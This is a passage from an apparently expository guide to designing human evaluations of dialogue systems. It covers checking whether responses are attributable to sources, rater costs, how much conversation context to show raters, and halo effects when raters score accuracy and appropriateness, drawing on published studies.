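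None of the five descriptions mentions neutral reviews, so a set with two positive and two neutral reviews fits none of them. The method can also miss invented details, such as praise for a hotel's sea view when the reviews mention mountains. The workers who scored sentiment compared only the balance of opinion. Others judged whether a response gave relevant and useful information on the topic the user had asked about, but according to the paper's appendix they did not see the reviews (the main text implies that they did). A response praising the wrong view could therefore score well on both measures.

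The same idea would work for ordinary facts. A rater who has to type the price from the snippet before scoring is less likely to accept an incorrect "$15" in a fluent response.

### What the checks cost

The times below combine all raters. The times for WikiChat and the customer reviews are calculated from the pay per task and the approximate hourly rate.

| Protocol | Raters and time | Minutes per response |
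|---|---|---|
| AIS, for conversations | 5 raters, 73 seconds each | 6.1 |
| Semnani and colleagues | 3 raters, 1 minute per claim, 3.6 claims | 10.8 |
| Zhao and colleagues, sentiment only | 3 raters, 97 seconds for 7 responses | 0.7 |

The review task is cheap because each worker reads the evidence once and then scores seven responses to the same question. It paid $0.40, 60% more than the $0.25 paid for tasks without sentiment labeling, because of the extra reading and labeling.

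WikiChat's raters saw a new set of five passages for each claim, each up to 120 words long. They were paid $0.20 for each claim they checked, which allowed for about one minute. Few people can read 600 words carefully in that time, so the raters probably skimmed for a relevant sentence. Labeling all 5,974 claims three times cost about $3,600, not counting the researchers' own searches.

The AIS figure comes from experienced raters. The same team took 137 seconds per item when it started regular work, and 375 seconds in a pilot that required written reasons. An evaluator who recruits new raters for a single study should plan for times closer to these slower ones.

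The time a search takes is harder to predict, because there is always another page to read. Raters paid per task also have a reason to stop at the first page that agrees with the response. A faster design is to check every claim against a snippet and search only for the claims that the snippet does not cover. Suppose a snippet check takes 20 seconds, a search takes 3 minutes, and 150 of 1,000 claims need a search. Each rater then spends 5.6 + 7.5 = 13.1 hours, compared with 50 hours for searching every claim. However, if a snippet is outdated, raters will accept a claim that agrees with it without searching further.

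### Rules for the hard cases

Whichever design the evaluator chooses, the instructions have to settle some cases in advance.

**True but unsupported.** In an AIS example, a user asks when the New York subway opened. The chatbot answers "late 1904", but the document says only 1904. The subway did open in October 1904, but an AIS rater has to answer "no" because the document does not support "late". A LaMDA rater who searched would probably answer "yes". WikiChat's raters would report that they did not have enough information, and the researchers would then look elsewhere in Wikipedia.

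The strict rule suits a hotel chatbot that should answer only from approved pages, because nobody at the hotel has confirmed the extra detail. The rule is too harsh for a general chatbot, and the rater should instead search to check whether the detail is correct.

Human writers can also score far below machines under the strict rule. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* reports ratings for Wizard of Wikipedia, a collection of conversations whose writers could draw on Wikipedia. Raters found 15.6% of the human responses fully supported, compared with 92.4% for the best model. The writers were free to add their own thoughts, such as "my parents are from kentucky!", which no encyclopedia could support. Reference responses are a fair standard for accuracy only if their writers followed the same rule as the chatbots.

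LaMDA's raters did not count personal statements as factual claims. This is reasonable for a chatbot that plays a character, but a booking assistant that says "I stayed there last summer" is making a false claim that could persuade a customer to book, so the evaluator should count it as an error.

Raters who suspect an error in the reference page should still score the response against it and report the suspected error separately. The evaluator can then correct the page and have the item rated again. AIS raters had a button for flagging items they could not judge, including those with vague or highly technical documents, and flagged ratings did not count.

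However, raters could also flag garbled responses. In a test of captions for tables, raters flagged 6% of one model's captions and none of another's, citing problems such as unreadable characters. Leaving out those captions favored the model that produced them. It is fairer to remove an item only when the reference is at fault, and then to remove it for every system. A garbled response should stay in and count as a failure.

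Some responses, such as "That's a great idea", contain no facts to check. On a five-point scale, one rater might give this response a 5 because nothing is wrong, and another might give it a 1 because nothing is confirmed, so such responses need their own label. In *Pointwise Mutual Information Based Metric and Decoding Strategy for Faithful Generation*, Nandwani, Kumar and colleagues (2023) used a benchmark that labels them "generic", but grouped them with unsupported responses when testing their automatic measure.

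Thoppilan and colleagues handled the problem with two percentages, groundedness and informativeness. Both count the responses whose factual claims are supported by sources. Groundedness divides that count by the number of responses that make factual claims, while informativeness divides it by the total number of responses. If a chatbot makes factual claims in 80 of 100 responses and sources support 60 of these, its groundedness is 75% and its informativeness is 60%. A second chatbot that makes factual claims in only 20 of 100 responses, 19 of them supported, scores 95% and 19%. Someone who saw only the groundedness scores would choose the second chatbot, even though it gave far fewer responses with supported claims.

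Questions can also imply claims, which the rater should check. For example, "Shall I reserve one of the free parking spaces?" implies that parking is free.

Suppose a chatbot correctly gives a garage's price, address, opening hours and payment method, but says the height limit is 7 feet when it is 6. Its claim score is 80%, and it fails under AIS (Attributable to Identified Sources). A mistake about the payment method would have produced the same results, although the wrong height limit is more serious because it could lead a driver to damage a van's roof. To account for this difference, the evaluator can list the most important facts before rating starts, such as prices, deadlines and safety limits, then fail any response that gets one wrong and report the share of supported claims alongside the pass rate.

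Under the AIS instructions, a response fails if missing context makes it misrepresent the source. If the FAQ page says that cancellation is free until 48 hours before arrival, and the chatbot says "Cancellation is free," the response fails. If the chatbot gives the full cancellation rule but does not mention that guests can cancel online, the response is less complete but still accurate.

Lassche and colleagues treat completeness as a separate part of correctness. They chose to study truthfulness first, partly because a customer who gets an incomplete answer can ask a follow-up question. A follow-up question could recover the missing online option, but a guest who reads "Cancellation is free" has no reason to ask one. To measure completeness, the evaluator can list the facts that a good answer needs and ask raters which ones the response contains.

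**Pronouns and missing context.** A user asks whether the Gonville Hotel accepts dogs, and the chatbot says it does. The user asks, "And the Lensfield?" The chatbot replies, "No, it doesn't." A rater who sees only this reply and the snippet about the Lensfield cannot tell what "it doesn't" refers to. Showing the rater the user's last question as well is enough in simpler cases, but not here, because that question doesn't mention dogs.

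Nandwani and colleagues found that dialogue context helps automatic checking too. Their measure compares how likely a language model is to produce a response with the document and without it. When the model also had the dialogue context, the measure identified 82% of the fully supported responses, up from 70%, and its precision rose from 59% to 61%.

AIS raters first see the whole conversation without the source. The source appears only if they judge that they can understand everything the response says. According to *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, hiding the source at this stage was crucial for keeping raters strict, since they might otherwise use it to guess what an unclear response meant.

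The results of both steps should be reported together, because the second alone can hide a large difference between models. On one set of conversations, raters found 43% of an untuned model's responses understandable, compared with 99% of a tuned model's. Of the understandable responses, they found similar shares fully supported, 82.6% for the untuned model and 87.9% for the tuned one. Overall, 36% of the untuned model's responses passed both steps, compared with 87% of the tuned model's.

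The source can also be unclear. In one AIS example, the document says that "the event" will take place in the Bahamas but never names the event. In another, a response about Ann Veneman cites a passage that refers to her only as "she" and "veneman", and three of the five raters rejected it. Printing the page's title above each snippet prevents many such problems. For example, a hotel snippet that reads "Parking costs $25 per day" is unclear without the hotel's name.

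Raters who see the conversation need to know whether it counts as evidence. Nandwani and colleagues call a response faithful if it follows from the document and the dialogue context together. By that definition, if a chatbot invents a swimming pool in one turn, a rater could count that turn as evidence when the chatbot mentions the pool again. AIS raters use the conversation only to work out what the response means. That is the safer rule for facts about the hotel, but the chatbot may repeat facts the user has given about themselves, such as that they are bringing two dogs, even though no FAQ page mentions them.

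An evaluator who still wants to hide the conversation can have someone rewrite the response to be self-contained. "No, it doesn't" becomes "The Lensfield Hotel does not accept dogs," which a rater can check against the snippet without seeing the chatbot's wording. WikiChat's claims were self-contained, though its raters also saw the original response and the user's last message. The rewriter may unintentionally improve a response, such as by choosing the right hotel when the chatbot's "it" could have meant either of two hotels. If raters see only the rewritten version, someone else has to compare a sample of the rewrites with the original conversations.

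## Judging appropriateness: how much of the conversation to show

An appropriateness score depends on how much of the conversation is on the rater's screen and on what the instructions mean by "appropriate".

### What counts as appropriate

Like Kim and colleagues in DSTC9, Mousavi and colleagues asked whether a response followed naturally, but they added a separate question about whether it referred to anything in the dialogue. They published their protocol for others to reuse. Zhao and colleagues also required an appropriate response to be fluent, and they covered relevance and usefulness in a separate rating called "aspect accuracy".

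Suppose a guest asks what parking costs at the Boston hotel, and the chatbot replies, "I'm not sure, sorry. Can I help with anything else?" The right appropriateness score for that reply depends on the guest's question.

| Question to the rater | Reasonable answer |
|---|---|
| How naturally is it connected to the conversation? (Kim and colleagues) | 4 or 5 |
| Is it appropriate? (Mousavi and colleagues) | Yes |
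| Does it refer to the context of the dialogue? (Mousavi and colleagues) | No |
| Is it relevant and useful for what the user asked about? (Zhao and colleagues) | 1 |

A chatbot that gave this reply to every question could do well on the first two rows without ever helping anyone.

Studies also use "coherence" differently. Mousavi and colleagues let raters cite coherence with the dialogue as their reason for calling a response appropriate. *Evaluating Open-Domain Dialogues in Latent Space with Next Sentence Prediction* (2023) had annotators score coherence and appropriateness separately, and defined coherence as whether the content was well structured, logical and meaningful.

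The answer options can also affect the ratings. Mousavi and colleagues offered "I don't know" as a third choice, but defined it as covering responses that only partly make sense in the dialogue. The clumsy answer with the right parking price fits that definition. A rater who follows the definition should therefore choose "I don't know" even when they know precisely what is wrong with the answer, while one who goes by the label will probably choose "not appropriate". The researchers also calculated agreement after removing every response that any rater had marked "I don't know", which by their definition removes partly appropriate responses as well as puzzling ones.

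### Forty film recommendations

Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2024), in *Context Does Matter*, measured what happens when raters see more or less of a conversation. They took 40 conversations from ReDial, a collection in which one person looks for a film and another, standing in for the chatbot, recommends some. The conversations typically had 10 or 11 messages. Three workers judged one response from each conversation on each of two questions:

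- **Relevance.** Does the recommended film fit what the user asked for? Workers answered yes or no, or noted that the response recommended nothing.
- **Usefulness.** How useful is the response to this user? Workers chose between low, moderate and high, and they also saw the user's next message. A film of the right genre is relevant, but it is not useful to someone who dislikes the lead actor.

In the first phase, workers saw the user's latest message and the response, preceded by none, three or seven of the earlier messages. In the second phase, they saw a substitute for the earlier messages instead. The researchers recruited 78 workers in all and measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree.

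| Shown besides the latest exchange | Kappa, relevance | Kappa, usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| 3 earlier messages | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| 7 earlier messages | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| The user's first request | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| A summary by GPT-4 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| The user's need, as worded by GPT-4 | 0.51 | 0.53 |

Workers who saw no earlier messages were more generous on both questions. If the user's latest message is "Do you know any others like that?", a worker who cannot see what "that" refers to has no grounds for rejecting the recommended film. Siro and colleagues conclude that workers made assumptions about the earlier request and gave the response the benefit of the doubt. This would also explain the lower agreement on relevance, since workers may make different assumptions.

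Translation raters are lenient for the same reason. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) describes a machine translation of a news article that translates one festival's name in two different ways. A rater who sees only the sentence with the second version, "2016 Python Cultural Festival", has little reason to object. Raters who judged whole documents for faithfulness to the original significantly preferred human translations, but those who judged isolated sentences did not.

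The results for usefulness were different because workers could see the user's next message. A reply such as "Great, I'll watch it tonight" is strong evidence that the response was useful, so workers already agreed fairly well without any earlier messages. The whole conversation could contradict that evidence. In some cases, the recommender repeated a film that the user had already mentioned or seen, and the user still replied that they intended to watch it. Workers could then call the response useful because of the reply or not useful because of the history. Kappa may therefore have been lower, at 0.56, because workers with more information noticed a real conflict and had no rule for resolving it. The instructions could include one, such as giving priority to the user's reaction.

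The amount of context also changed the labels. For relevance, labels from workers who saw no earlier messages matched labels from workers who saw seven in 61% of cases. Two sets of random yes-or-no labels would match about half the time if both answers were equally common. For usefulness, the labels matched in only 15% of cases, although workers within each group agreed reasonably well. If one chatbot's raters see only the latest exchange and another's see the full conversation, much of the difference between the chatbots' scores may come from how much of the conversation the raters see.

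None of these labels measures appropriateness in the DSTC9 sense, because a response can recommend a relevant film in a very awkward sentence. But the reason for the raters' generosity also applies to appropriateness. The question "Which city are you visiting?" seems perfectly natural to a rater who can't see that the user has already said Boston.

### A request or a summary instead of the history

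Reading seven messages to judge one sentence is slow, so the second phase tested three shortcuts. The first was the user's initial request, which the researchers found by searching the opening messages for phrases such as "looking for" and "recommend me". GPT-4 wrote the other two, a summary less than half as long as the conversation and a single statement beginning "the user wants".

Showing the user's own words worked best, with higher agreement than the full history on both relevance and usefulness. A machine-written summary raised agreement on relevance slightly, from 0.53 to 0.60, but left agreement on usefulness about the same. A machine-written statement of the user's need did worse than showing no context.

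The first request probably worked well as context because ReDial users tend to want the same kind of film throughout. Someone planning a trip changes the subject more often. In the earlier example of the user with a dog, the conversation moves from a train to a hotel, and a rater who saw only the request for a train could not tell whether a reply about the Lensfield Hotel fit the conversation.

The choice of substitute also affected how many responses workers considered useful. Of the same 40 responses, they labeled 60% "not useful" when they saw the first request, 47.5% when they saw GPT-4's statement of the need and 45% when they saw the summary. The first request gave the highest agreement on usefulness, but labels based on the summary were more consistent with those from the other versions. Siro and colleagues acknowledge that workers who saw the first request may have agreed on a label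 that was not the most accurate.

Summaries need careful checking. The researchers required each summary to mention at least two-thirds of the films in the conversation, had GPT-4 replace 15 that did not, and read a sample of 30%. But a summary could pass the automatic check while omitting the one film that the user had already seen. Workers also complained that summaries did not convey the user's emotions. One published example ends by stating that the user is interested in the recommended film, which would give away the answer if that film were the one being evaluated.

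### More agreement does not mean better labels

Differences in kappa are easy to overestimate with 40 responses. On a yes-or-no question where both answers are equally common, a kappa of 0.53 means two raters match on 76.5% of responses, or about 31 of 40, and a kappa of 0.70 means they match on 85%, or 34 of 40. The rise for relevance is plausible and was steady across the three context lengths, but it depends on a few responses. Because raters had only two or three options, the study also could not detect small changes that a five-point rating might have shown.

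Agreement on ReDial can be much lower under other conditions. In *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, 124 workers rated 200 whole ReDial conversations on 18 qualities, using five-point scales. Agreement on usefulness was only 0.27 on a similar chance-corrected measure. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but showing raters the full conversation does not guarantee a kappa of 0.6 or 0.7.

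Siro and colleagues had no ratings from the original users, so they could not establish which labels were correct. When the correct answer is known, accuracy can be compared with agreement, and one can rise without the other. *Who Is Talking to the Agent?* (2026) had four people work out whom a speaker in a shared virtual world was addressing. From the words alone, they were right 54.5% of the time, about the same as guessing. On a different set of items with an added line of spatial information, they were right 71.6% of the time, but their agreement stayed very low (a kappa of 0.13 without the line and 0.10 with it).

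Results from professional translators call for similar caution. Castilho (2021), in *Document-Level Machine Translation Evaluation Project*, had translators score sentences either in isolation or with the full text available. On one of two test sets, they agreed with each other more when scoring isolated sentences. But they reported that errors of meaning were easier to recognize with the full text, rating the ease at 5.3 out of 6, compared with 4.1 for isolated sentences.

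Extra context may also leave the ranking of systems unchanged. *Contextualized Evaluations* added details about the user to vague questions, such as whether someone who asks if coffee is healthy has high blood pressure. Human agreement on which of two answers was better rose by 2.7 to 5.3 percentage points for three pairs of models, but none of the increases was statistically significant. The preferred model stayed the same in every pair, although one model's lead shrank from 21 points to 9 as more comparisons ended in a tie. Raters did judge differently with the added details, giving fewer reasons based on style.

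### Showing what the user said next

A companion study, *Rethinking the Evaluation of Dialogue Systems* (Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke, 2024), isolates the effect of the user's next message. In it, 84 workers scored the responses in 100 exchanges from ReDial on a slider from 0 to 100. Some saw only the request and the response, and others also saw the user's follow-up.

| | Without follow-up | With follow-up |
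|---|---|---|
| Median relevance | 71 | 65 |
| Median usefulness | 70 | 56 |
| Kappa, relevance | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| Kappa, usefulness | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Correlation of relevance with experts' satisfaction ratings | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| Correlation of usefulness with experts' satisfaction ratings | 0.55 | 0.66 |

Without the follow-up, workers scored usefulness much as they scored relevance, because they had little to distinguish the two. When the follow-up showed that the user had already watched the film, they could mark the film as relevant but not useful. Their usefulness scores moved closer to the judgments of two experts on user satisfaction, though the workers agreed with each other slightly less. If the experts also saw the follow-up, some of this improvement comes from both groups having the same information.

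Seeing the follow-up made relevance ratings worse by the same test. Some workers based their scores on the user's reaction, giving high relevance scores to films that did not match the request but that the user accepted, and low scores to films that matched but that the user disliked.

Siro and colleagues also argue that follow-ups help workers agree when a request is vague or complicated. For each quality, they took the half of the exchanges (about 50) on which workers disagreed most without the follow-up, and counted how many moved into the half with less disagreement when workers saw the follow-up. The counts ranged from 18 to 25. If disagreement were random and the follow-up had no effect, about 25 would still have moved, so these counts are not evidence of an improvement.

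An earlier experiment did find higher agreement when raters saw the next message. In *Beyond Turing*, Eskenazi, Mehri and colleagues (2019) scored 120 responses from four collections for user satisfaction, with and without that message. Agreement was higher with it in all four collections, in one case rising from 0.36 to 0.62. Scores were higher without the message for 35.0% of the responses and lower for 18.6%, so hiding it made raters more generous on balance. The four raters were the researchers themselves, testing their own proposal, so the result is weaker than one from independent raters.

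Two of their examples show what a rater can and cannot learn from the user's next message. In one, a user asks how hard a climb is, gets a sensible answer and then changes the subject. The answer scored 5 without the user's reaction and 3 with it. In the other, a bus information service asks where the caller is leaving from, misses the answer and plays a garbled help message. The caller patiently names a street. The help message scored 2 without the caller's reply and 5 with it. The caller may have been satisfied, or may just have ignored the message and answered the original question. Either way, the message followed awkwardly from the conversation, and a rater judging appropriateness should not have to raise its score because the caller coped with it.

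### Choosing the context length

How much of the conversation to show raters depends on the question the evaluation is meant to answer, how far back the conversations refer, and the budget. An evaluator can decide in five steps.

1. **Fix the question.** For appropriateness, show the turns before the response and hide the next one. If usefulness also matters, make it a separate task that includes the user's reaction, and state what to do when that reaction conflicts with earlier turns.

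2. **Check how far back raters need to look.** Read about 50 of the conversations and note, for each response, the earliest turn needed to judge it. If the last two exchanges are enough in 48 cases, a short context is a serious option. Booking conversations often need more, because the user may give the city or the number of guests at the start.

3. **Mention the earlier turns in the instructions.** In *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (Kim, Zouhar and colleagues, 2026), professional translators scored sentences within documents. Some documents came from one translation system and others mixed sentences from several. Average scores were almost identical, at 86.1 and 86.9 out of 100. Yet when the researchers asked other raters which of two passages read like the work of one translator, they picked the consistent one 87.3% of the time. They could perceive the inconsistency,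 but the scoring task gave translators no clear place to record it. "Does the response fit everything the user has said so far?" is therefore safer than "Is the response natural?"

4. **Run a pilot with a short and a full context.** Take 60 responses, including 20 that clash with a turn outside the short context, such as asking for a city the user has already named. If the systems produce too few of these, write some. Assign workers at random to one version, so that nobody rates a response after seeing more of its conversation elsewhere. With three workers per response in each version, this takes 360 ratings.

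5. **Compare the scores, then the agreement.** A useful context lowers the scores of the clashing responses and leaves the others roughly where they were. If agreement falls with the full context, read the responses that divided the workers before blaming the length. The instructions may not cover a conflict that only the full conversation reveals.

Suppose the pilot gives these average scores for appropriateness.

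| | Last exchange only | Full conversation |
|---|---|---|
| 20 responses that clash with an earlier turn | 4.3 | 2.1 |
| 40 other responses | 4.2 | 4.1 |

Workers with the short context missed the clashes completely. The effect on the final ranking depends on how often each system makes such mistakes. If one system makes them in 2% of its responses and another in 7%, the short context hides a difference of 0.05 × 2.2 = 0.11 points. That is as large as the gap between the highest and lowest combined ratings of the DSTC9 finalists after removing the detection penalty.

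Raters need more time when they see the full conversation. *On User Interfaces for Large-Scale Document-Level Human Evaluation of Machine Translation Outputs* (2021) found that showing a whole document could lengthen the time per segment by as much as 68%. If a rating takes 30 seconds with the short context, it might take 50 with the full conversation. Three ratings for each of 2,000 responses would then take about 84 hours instead of 50, while the pilot takes only about 4.

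If the full version is better but too expensive, a second pilot can test showing workers only the user's first request and the last two exchanges. This shorter version is good enough if workers give the clashing responses scores close to 2.1.

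## Testing whether raters keep accuracy and appropriateness apart

A rater with the right material on the screen can still score the wrong quality. In the invented parking example, three raters gave the smooth answer with the wrong price an average of 4.67 for accuracy because it read well. Using separate raters for accuracy and appropriateness should make this less likely, but it prevents only some of the ways one quality can affect the score for the other.

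### How an impression spreads

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *The Halo Effect*, showed how an overall impression of a person can influence ratings of separate traits. In their study, 118 psychology students each watched one of two filmed interviews with the same Belgian instructor, who was warm and respectful toward his students in one and cold and distrustful in the other. Most students who saw the warm film found his appearance appealing, while most who saw the cold one found it irritating. Ratings of his mannerisms and accent differed in the same direction. When 34 other students watched the films without sound, they rated his appearance and mannerisms almost the same in both, so the difference in those ratings came from the soundtrack.

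The students did not notice the effect. Most of those asked said their liking for the instructor had not changed their other ratings. An evaluator therefore learns little by asking raters whether a response's wording influenced them.

Nisbett and Wilson contrast this result with a weaker kind of halo, in which people who like someone make favorable guesses about things they cannot observe. A rater who judges accuracy without a document has to guess in this way, but one with the snippet can read the price. A smooth answer can then mislead the rater only by making them check less carefully or discount what they read.

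Elangovan and colleagues cite research finding that a statement can seem true because it is repeated, familiar or easy to read, and that a native speaker can seem more truthful than someone with a foreign accent. They recommend splitting responses into single facts before checking them. A claim such as "parking costs $25" has very little style to influence a rater.

### Responses to the wrong request

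Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether crowd workers could judge several criteria independently. They collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and answers to how-to questions, from four language models and from human writers. One group of workers checked each response for ten kinds of error, such as factual errors, irrelevant material and self-contradiction, and answered yes or no for each. Another group rated overall quality from 1 to 5.

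The researchers also inserted distractors, responses that the same model had written for a different request. For example, a worker might see a request for a sloe gin recipe followed by instructions for cleaning a carpet. Such a response should get a low relevance rating, but the mismatch doesn't affect its factual accuracy. The researchers instructed workers to judge factuality regardless of the request and to accept information that was correct but irrelevant.

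Workers rightly marked the distractors down for irrelevance and inconsistency with the request, and did not penalize them for repetition, refusal or formatting. But they also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions, although neither depends on the request. Hosking and colleagues suspect that workers quickly decided a response was bad and then judged it more likely to contain errors.

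The factuality result has a more innocent explanation. A description of a kettle placed under the specifications for a lamp looks like a false description of the lamp, whatever instructions workers are given. The self-contradiction result is harder to explain away, because workers can judge self-contradiction from the response alone.

Workers rated the distractor below the response next to it more than 97% of the time, so inattention was not the main cause. A rater can pass this kind of attention check and still mix up the criteria.

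### Errors in confident text

In the second experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave five models hidden instructions to sound hesitant or assertive, or to use simple or complex language. They also collected responses without these instructions, for a total of 1,500. Crowd workers marked the errors as before. The researchers checked 300 responses for each type of error themselves to estimate the true error rates. The table shows the percentage of responses with an error, excluding refusals.

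| Instruction to the model | Factual errors, crowd | Factual errors, researchers | Inconsistent with request, crowd | Inconsistent with request, researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3 | 20.3 | 5.0 | 15.2 |
| Sound hesitant | 7.1 | 12.5 | 8.5 | 14.6 |
| Sound assertive | 2.2 | 24.6 | 2.6 | 19.3 |
| Use simple language | 5.1 | 25.0 | 4.1 | 16.7 |
| Use complex language | 4.4 | 18.6 | 2.4 | 10.2 |

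Crowd workers reported factual errors less than a third as often in assertive text as in hesitant text, but the researchers found errors twice as often in the assertive text. An evaluator who relied on the crowd would have ranked the two styles in the wrong order. Complex language made little difference to how often the crowd reported factual errors.

The researchers' percentages correspond to only about 6 errors in 48 hesitant responses and 14 in 57 assertive ones, so chance could explain much of the doubling. The researchers also knew what they were testing and could not help noticing a response's tone while checking it. But even if both styles were equally error-prone, the crowd's reports would still be misleading.

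The crowd's rates are low partly because of how the researchers combined the ratings. In the first experiment, four workers checked each response and the majority decided, with a tie counting as half an error. If each worker independently noticed a particular error 30% of the time, that error would count as 0.22 of an error on average. The second experiment used a similar procedure. Combining ratings this way widens the gap between the crowd and the researchers, but it cannot reverse the order of the two styles.

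These workers had no reference document for judging factuality. Their instructions were to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but they earned £0.60 for each pair of responses, at a median rate of more than £13 an hour. At that median rate, they spent less than three minutes reading a request and two responses and checking each response for seven kinds of error, so they can't have looked up much. DSTC9's accuracy raters had the relevant snippet in front of them, so the 22-point gap for assertive text does not show how many errors those raters would miss.

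However, giving raters a source may not be enough. For the summaries and product descriptions, the request contained the article or the specifications, so workers could check the response against it for inconsistencies, much as accuracy raters do. Tone still had the same effect. The crowd reported inconsistencies in 8.5% of hesitant responses and 2.6% of assertive ones, while the researchers found more in the assertive ones. A short snippet may protect raters better, because checking a price against one line is much quicker than checking a summary against a news article.

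### Length and confidence labels

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, had GPT-4 write twelve versions of an answer to each of 40 general questions. The versions differed in factual errors, language errors and length. One answer with major errors recommended ten cups of coffee a day to relieve stress. Crowd workers compared the answers in pairs, and the researchers converted their choices into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. The workers rated long answers with several major errors above short correct ones, at 1025 to 970. Experts who judged a sample of 200 pairs rated the short correct answers higher, at 1029 to 892.

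Wu and Aji then asked about accuracy, helpfulness and language separately. On accuracy, the crowd's choices gave short correct answers an Elo rating of 963 and short answers with major errors 955. Under the Elo formula, an 8-point lead gives an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−8/400)) = 51% in a direct comparison, barely above the 50% expected from chance. Each worker answered all three questions, without a reference document. Asking about accuracy separately evidently did not make these workers check the facts.

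A confidence label can also change how accurate an answer seems. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 American adults one chatbot answer each, about a houseplant, a physics problem or a blood-pressure drug. Some answers were wrong, including one that gave a starting dose five times too high. Most people also saw a sign of high or low confidence, such as a label or a percentage. Among those who did, perceived accuracy averaged 3.77 out of 5 for correct answers and 3.62 for incorrect ones. The averages for answers marked high-confidence and low-confidence were also 3.77 and 3.62, so the confidence signal affected ratings as much as actual correctness did.

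People with nothing else to go on can reasonably give some weight to a confidence label, although the labels in this experiment were unrelated to correctness. Warren and colleagues then revealed whether the answer was correct. On a five-point scale, trust in the chatbot rose by 0.45 on average if the answer was correct and fell by 1.42 if it was not. The researchers did not ask about accuracy again, but the change in trust suggests that participants had lacked the knowledge to spot the errors and cared about them once they knew.

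### Joint and separate rating compared

Halo effects typically arise when each rater gives several scores to the same performance (Eckes and Jin, 2022). If different raters score accuracy and appropriateness, no rater can carry an impression from one question to the other. Several studies have measured how much difference using separate raters makes, though none used exactly the DSTC9 design.

Ito and Kashima (2024), in *Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Multi-Criteria Crowd Assessment*, had crowd workers rate 50 restaurant reviews and 36 personal profiles from 1 to 5 on coherence, organization, writing style, readability and overall quality. Workers rated either one criterion per task or all five together. The average scores hardly changed, but a worker's scores for the same text were closer to each other when the worker rated all five criteria together. The variance of those scores was 37%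 lower for reviews (0.338 instead of 0.538) and 28% lower for profiles (0.404 instead of 0.558).

Some of this difference may come from day-to-day changes in people's ratings rather than from a halo effect. The single-criterion tasks ran on different days, and the researchers could calculate the variance only for workers who came back to rate the same text on another criterion. Day-to-day changes make scores collected separately look more distinct. The researchers could have measured this by asking some workers to rate the same criterion again on another day.

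Separate rating also cost twice as much, at five payments of $0.02 instead of one of $0.05. Ito and Kashima therefore tried to remove the halo from the joint ratings statistically. In their model, each worker's impression of a text varies randomly around the text's real quality plus the worker's general leniency. This impression raises or lowers all of the worker's scores for that text. With ratings from six workers, the correlation between the full model's estimates of overall quality and the separate ratings rose from 0.36 to 0.69 for reviews but fell from 0.73 to 0.67 for profiles, so the model is too inconsistent to replace separate rating.

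Rating qualities separately does not guarantee that they are all distinct. *Companion Studies of Rater Halo and Uniqueness of Analytic Scores* compared groups of essay raters who gave one score with a group who gave several. It found evidence of a halo effect among the raters who gave several, but also concluded that essay scores distinguish two underlying qualities at best. In a 2026 study, scores for 18 qualities of recommendation dialogues also largely moved together.

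*RankME* (Novikova, Dušek and Rieser, 2018) is the closest comparison to DSTC9. Workers rated short texts that three systems had generated from structured data. They scored informativeness (whether the text gave all the useful information in the data), naturalness (whether a native speaker could have written it) and overall quality, either all in one task or each in a separate task. Workers could see the data in every task except the separate naturalness task. These are the correlations on a six-point scale.

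| Pair of scores | One task | Separate tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Naturalness and overall quality | 0.54 | −0.01 |
| Naturalness and informativeness | 0.15 | −0.18 |
| Informativeness and overall quality | 0.00 | 0.54 |

Naturalness and informativeness are the pair most like appropriateness and accuracy. Their correlation was low even when one worker gave both scores, so there was little halo effect to remove. Novikova and colleagues separated the tasks and hid the data at the same time, so the experiment also can't show which change lowered the correlation. The last row suggests that hiding the data mattered, because the correlation between informativeness and overall quality rose when they too were rated in separate tasks, but with the data shown in both.

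The correlation of 0.54 between naturalness and overall quality is stronger evidence of bias. In the joint task, the reliability of these scores across workers was only 0.07 and 0.02, where 1 would be perfect. If real differences between the texts had caused the correlation, different workers would have given the same texts similar scores. The correlation must therefore have come largely from the workers themselves, either because an impression influenced both scores or because some workers scored everything higher than others did.

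Rating several things together can also change what an overall score means. Hosking and colleagues collected quality scores from workers who had just checked for errors and from workers who had not. In almost every case, errors were more closely related to the scores of the workers who had checked for them. An evaluator who wants an unprompted overall opinion should ask people who have not just checked for errors.

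### Why a high correlation does not prove a halo

*Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation (2019)*, which reports a challenge with 20 main competing systems, separated naturalness and quality in the same way. One stated benefit was minimizing the correlation between the two scores. But a lower correlation is not always better, because even perfect raters will give highly correlated scores if naturalness and quality really occur together.

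Jin and Chiu (2022), in *A mixture Rasch facets model for rater's illusory halo effects*, call a real connection between the rated qualities "true halo" and rater bias "illusory halo". Chatbot responses are likely to show true halo. If a chatbot picks the wrong snippet and answers a question about parking with the breakfast hours, the response is both inaccurate and out of place.

Suppose that 100 real responses fall into these groups.

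| | Appropriate | Not appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 70 | 10 |
| Not accurate | 5 | 15 |

Raters who classify every response perfectly will produce a correlation of (70 × 15 − 10 × 5) / √(80 × 20 × 75 × 25) = 0.58, even though their ratings contain no halo.

In *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*, Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026) had 193 people score language models on five aspects of perceived reliability, including factual accuracy and logical coherence. Scores on the different aspects correlated at 0.42 to 0.72, which the researchers treat as a sign that their scale measures a coherent set of qualities. The same correlations could also be a sign of a halo effect. The researchers did not check the models' answers for actual errors, so we can't tell from the data which interpretation is right.

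A low correlation between accuracy and appropriateness ratings does not prove that raters judged the two separately. Careless ratings correlate weakly with everything. And if a chatbot's accurate answers are mostly copied stiffly from its documents, the true correlation is negative, and a halo effect could raise the measured correlation to zero.

### A two-by-two test

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that demonstrating a halo effect requires an experiment. For a chatbot evaluation, this means writing responses whose accuracy and wording vary independently, as in the four parking answers.

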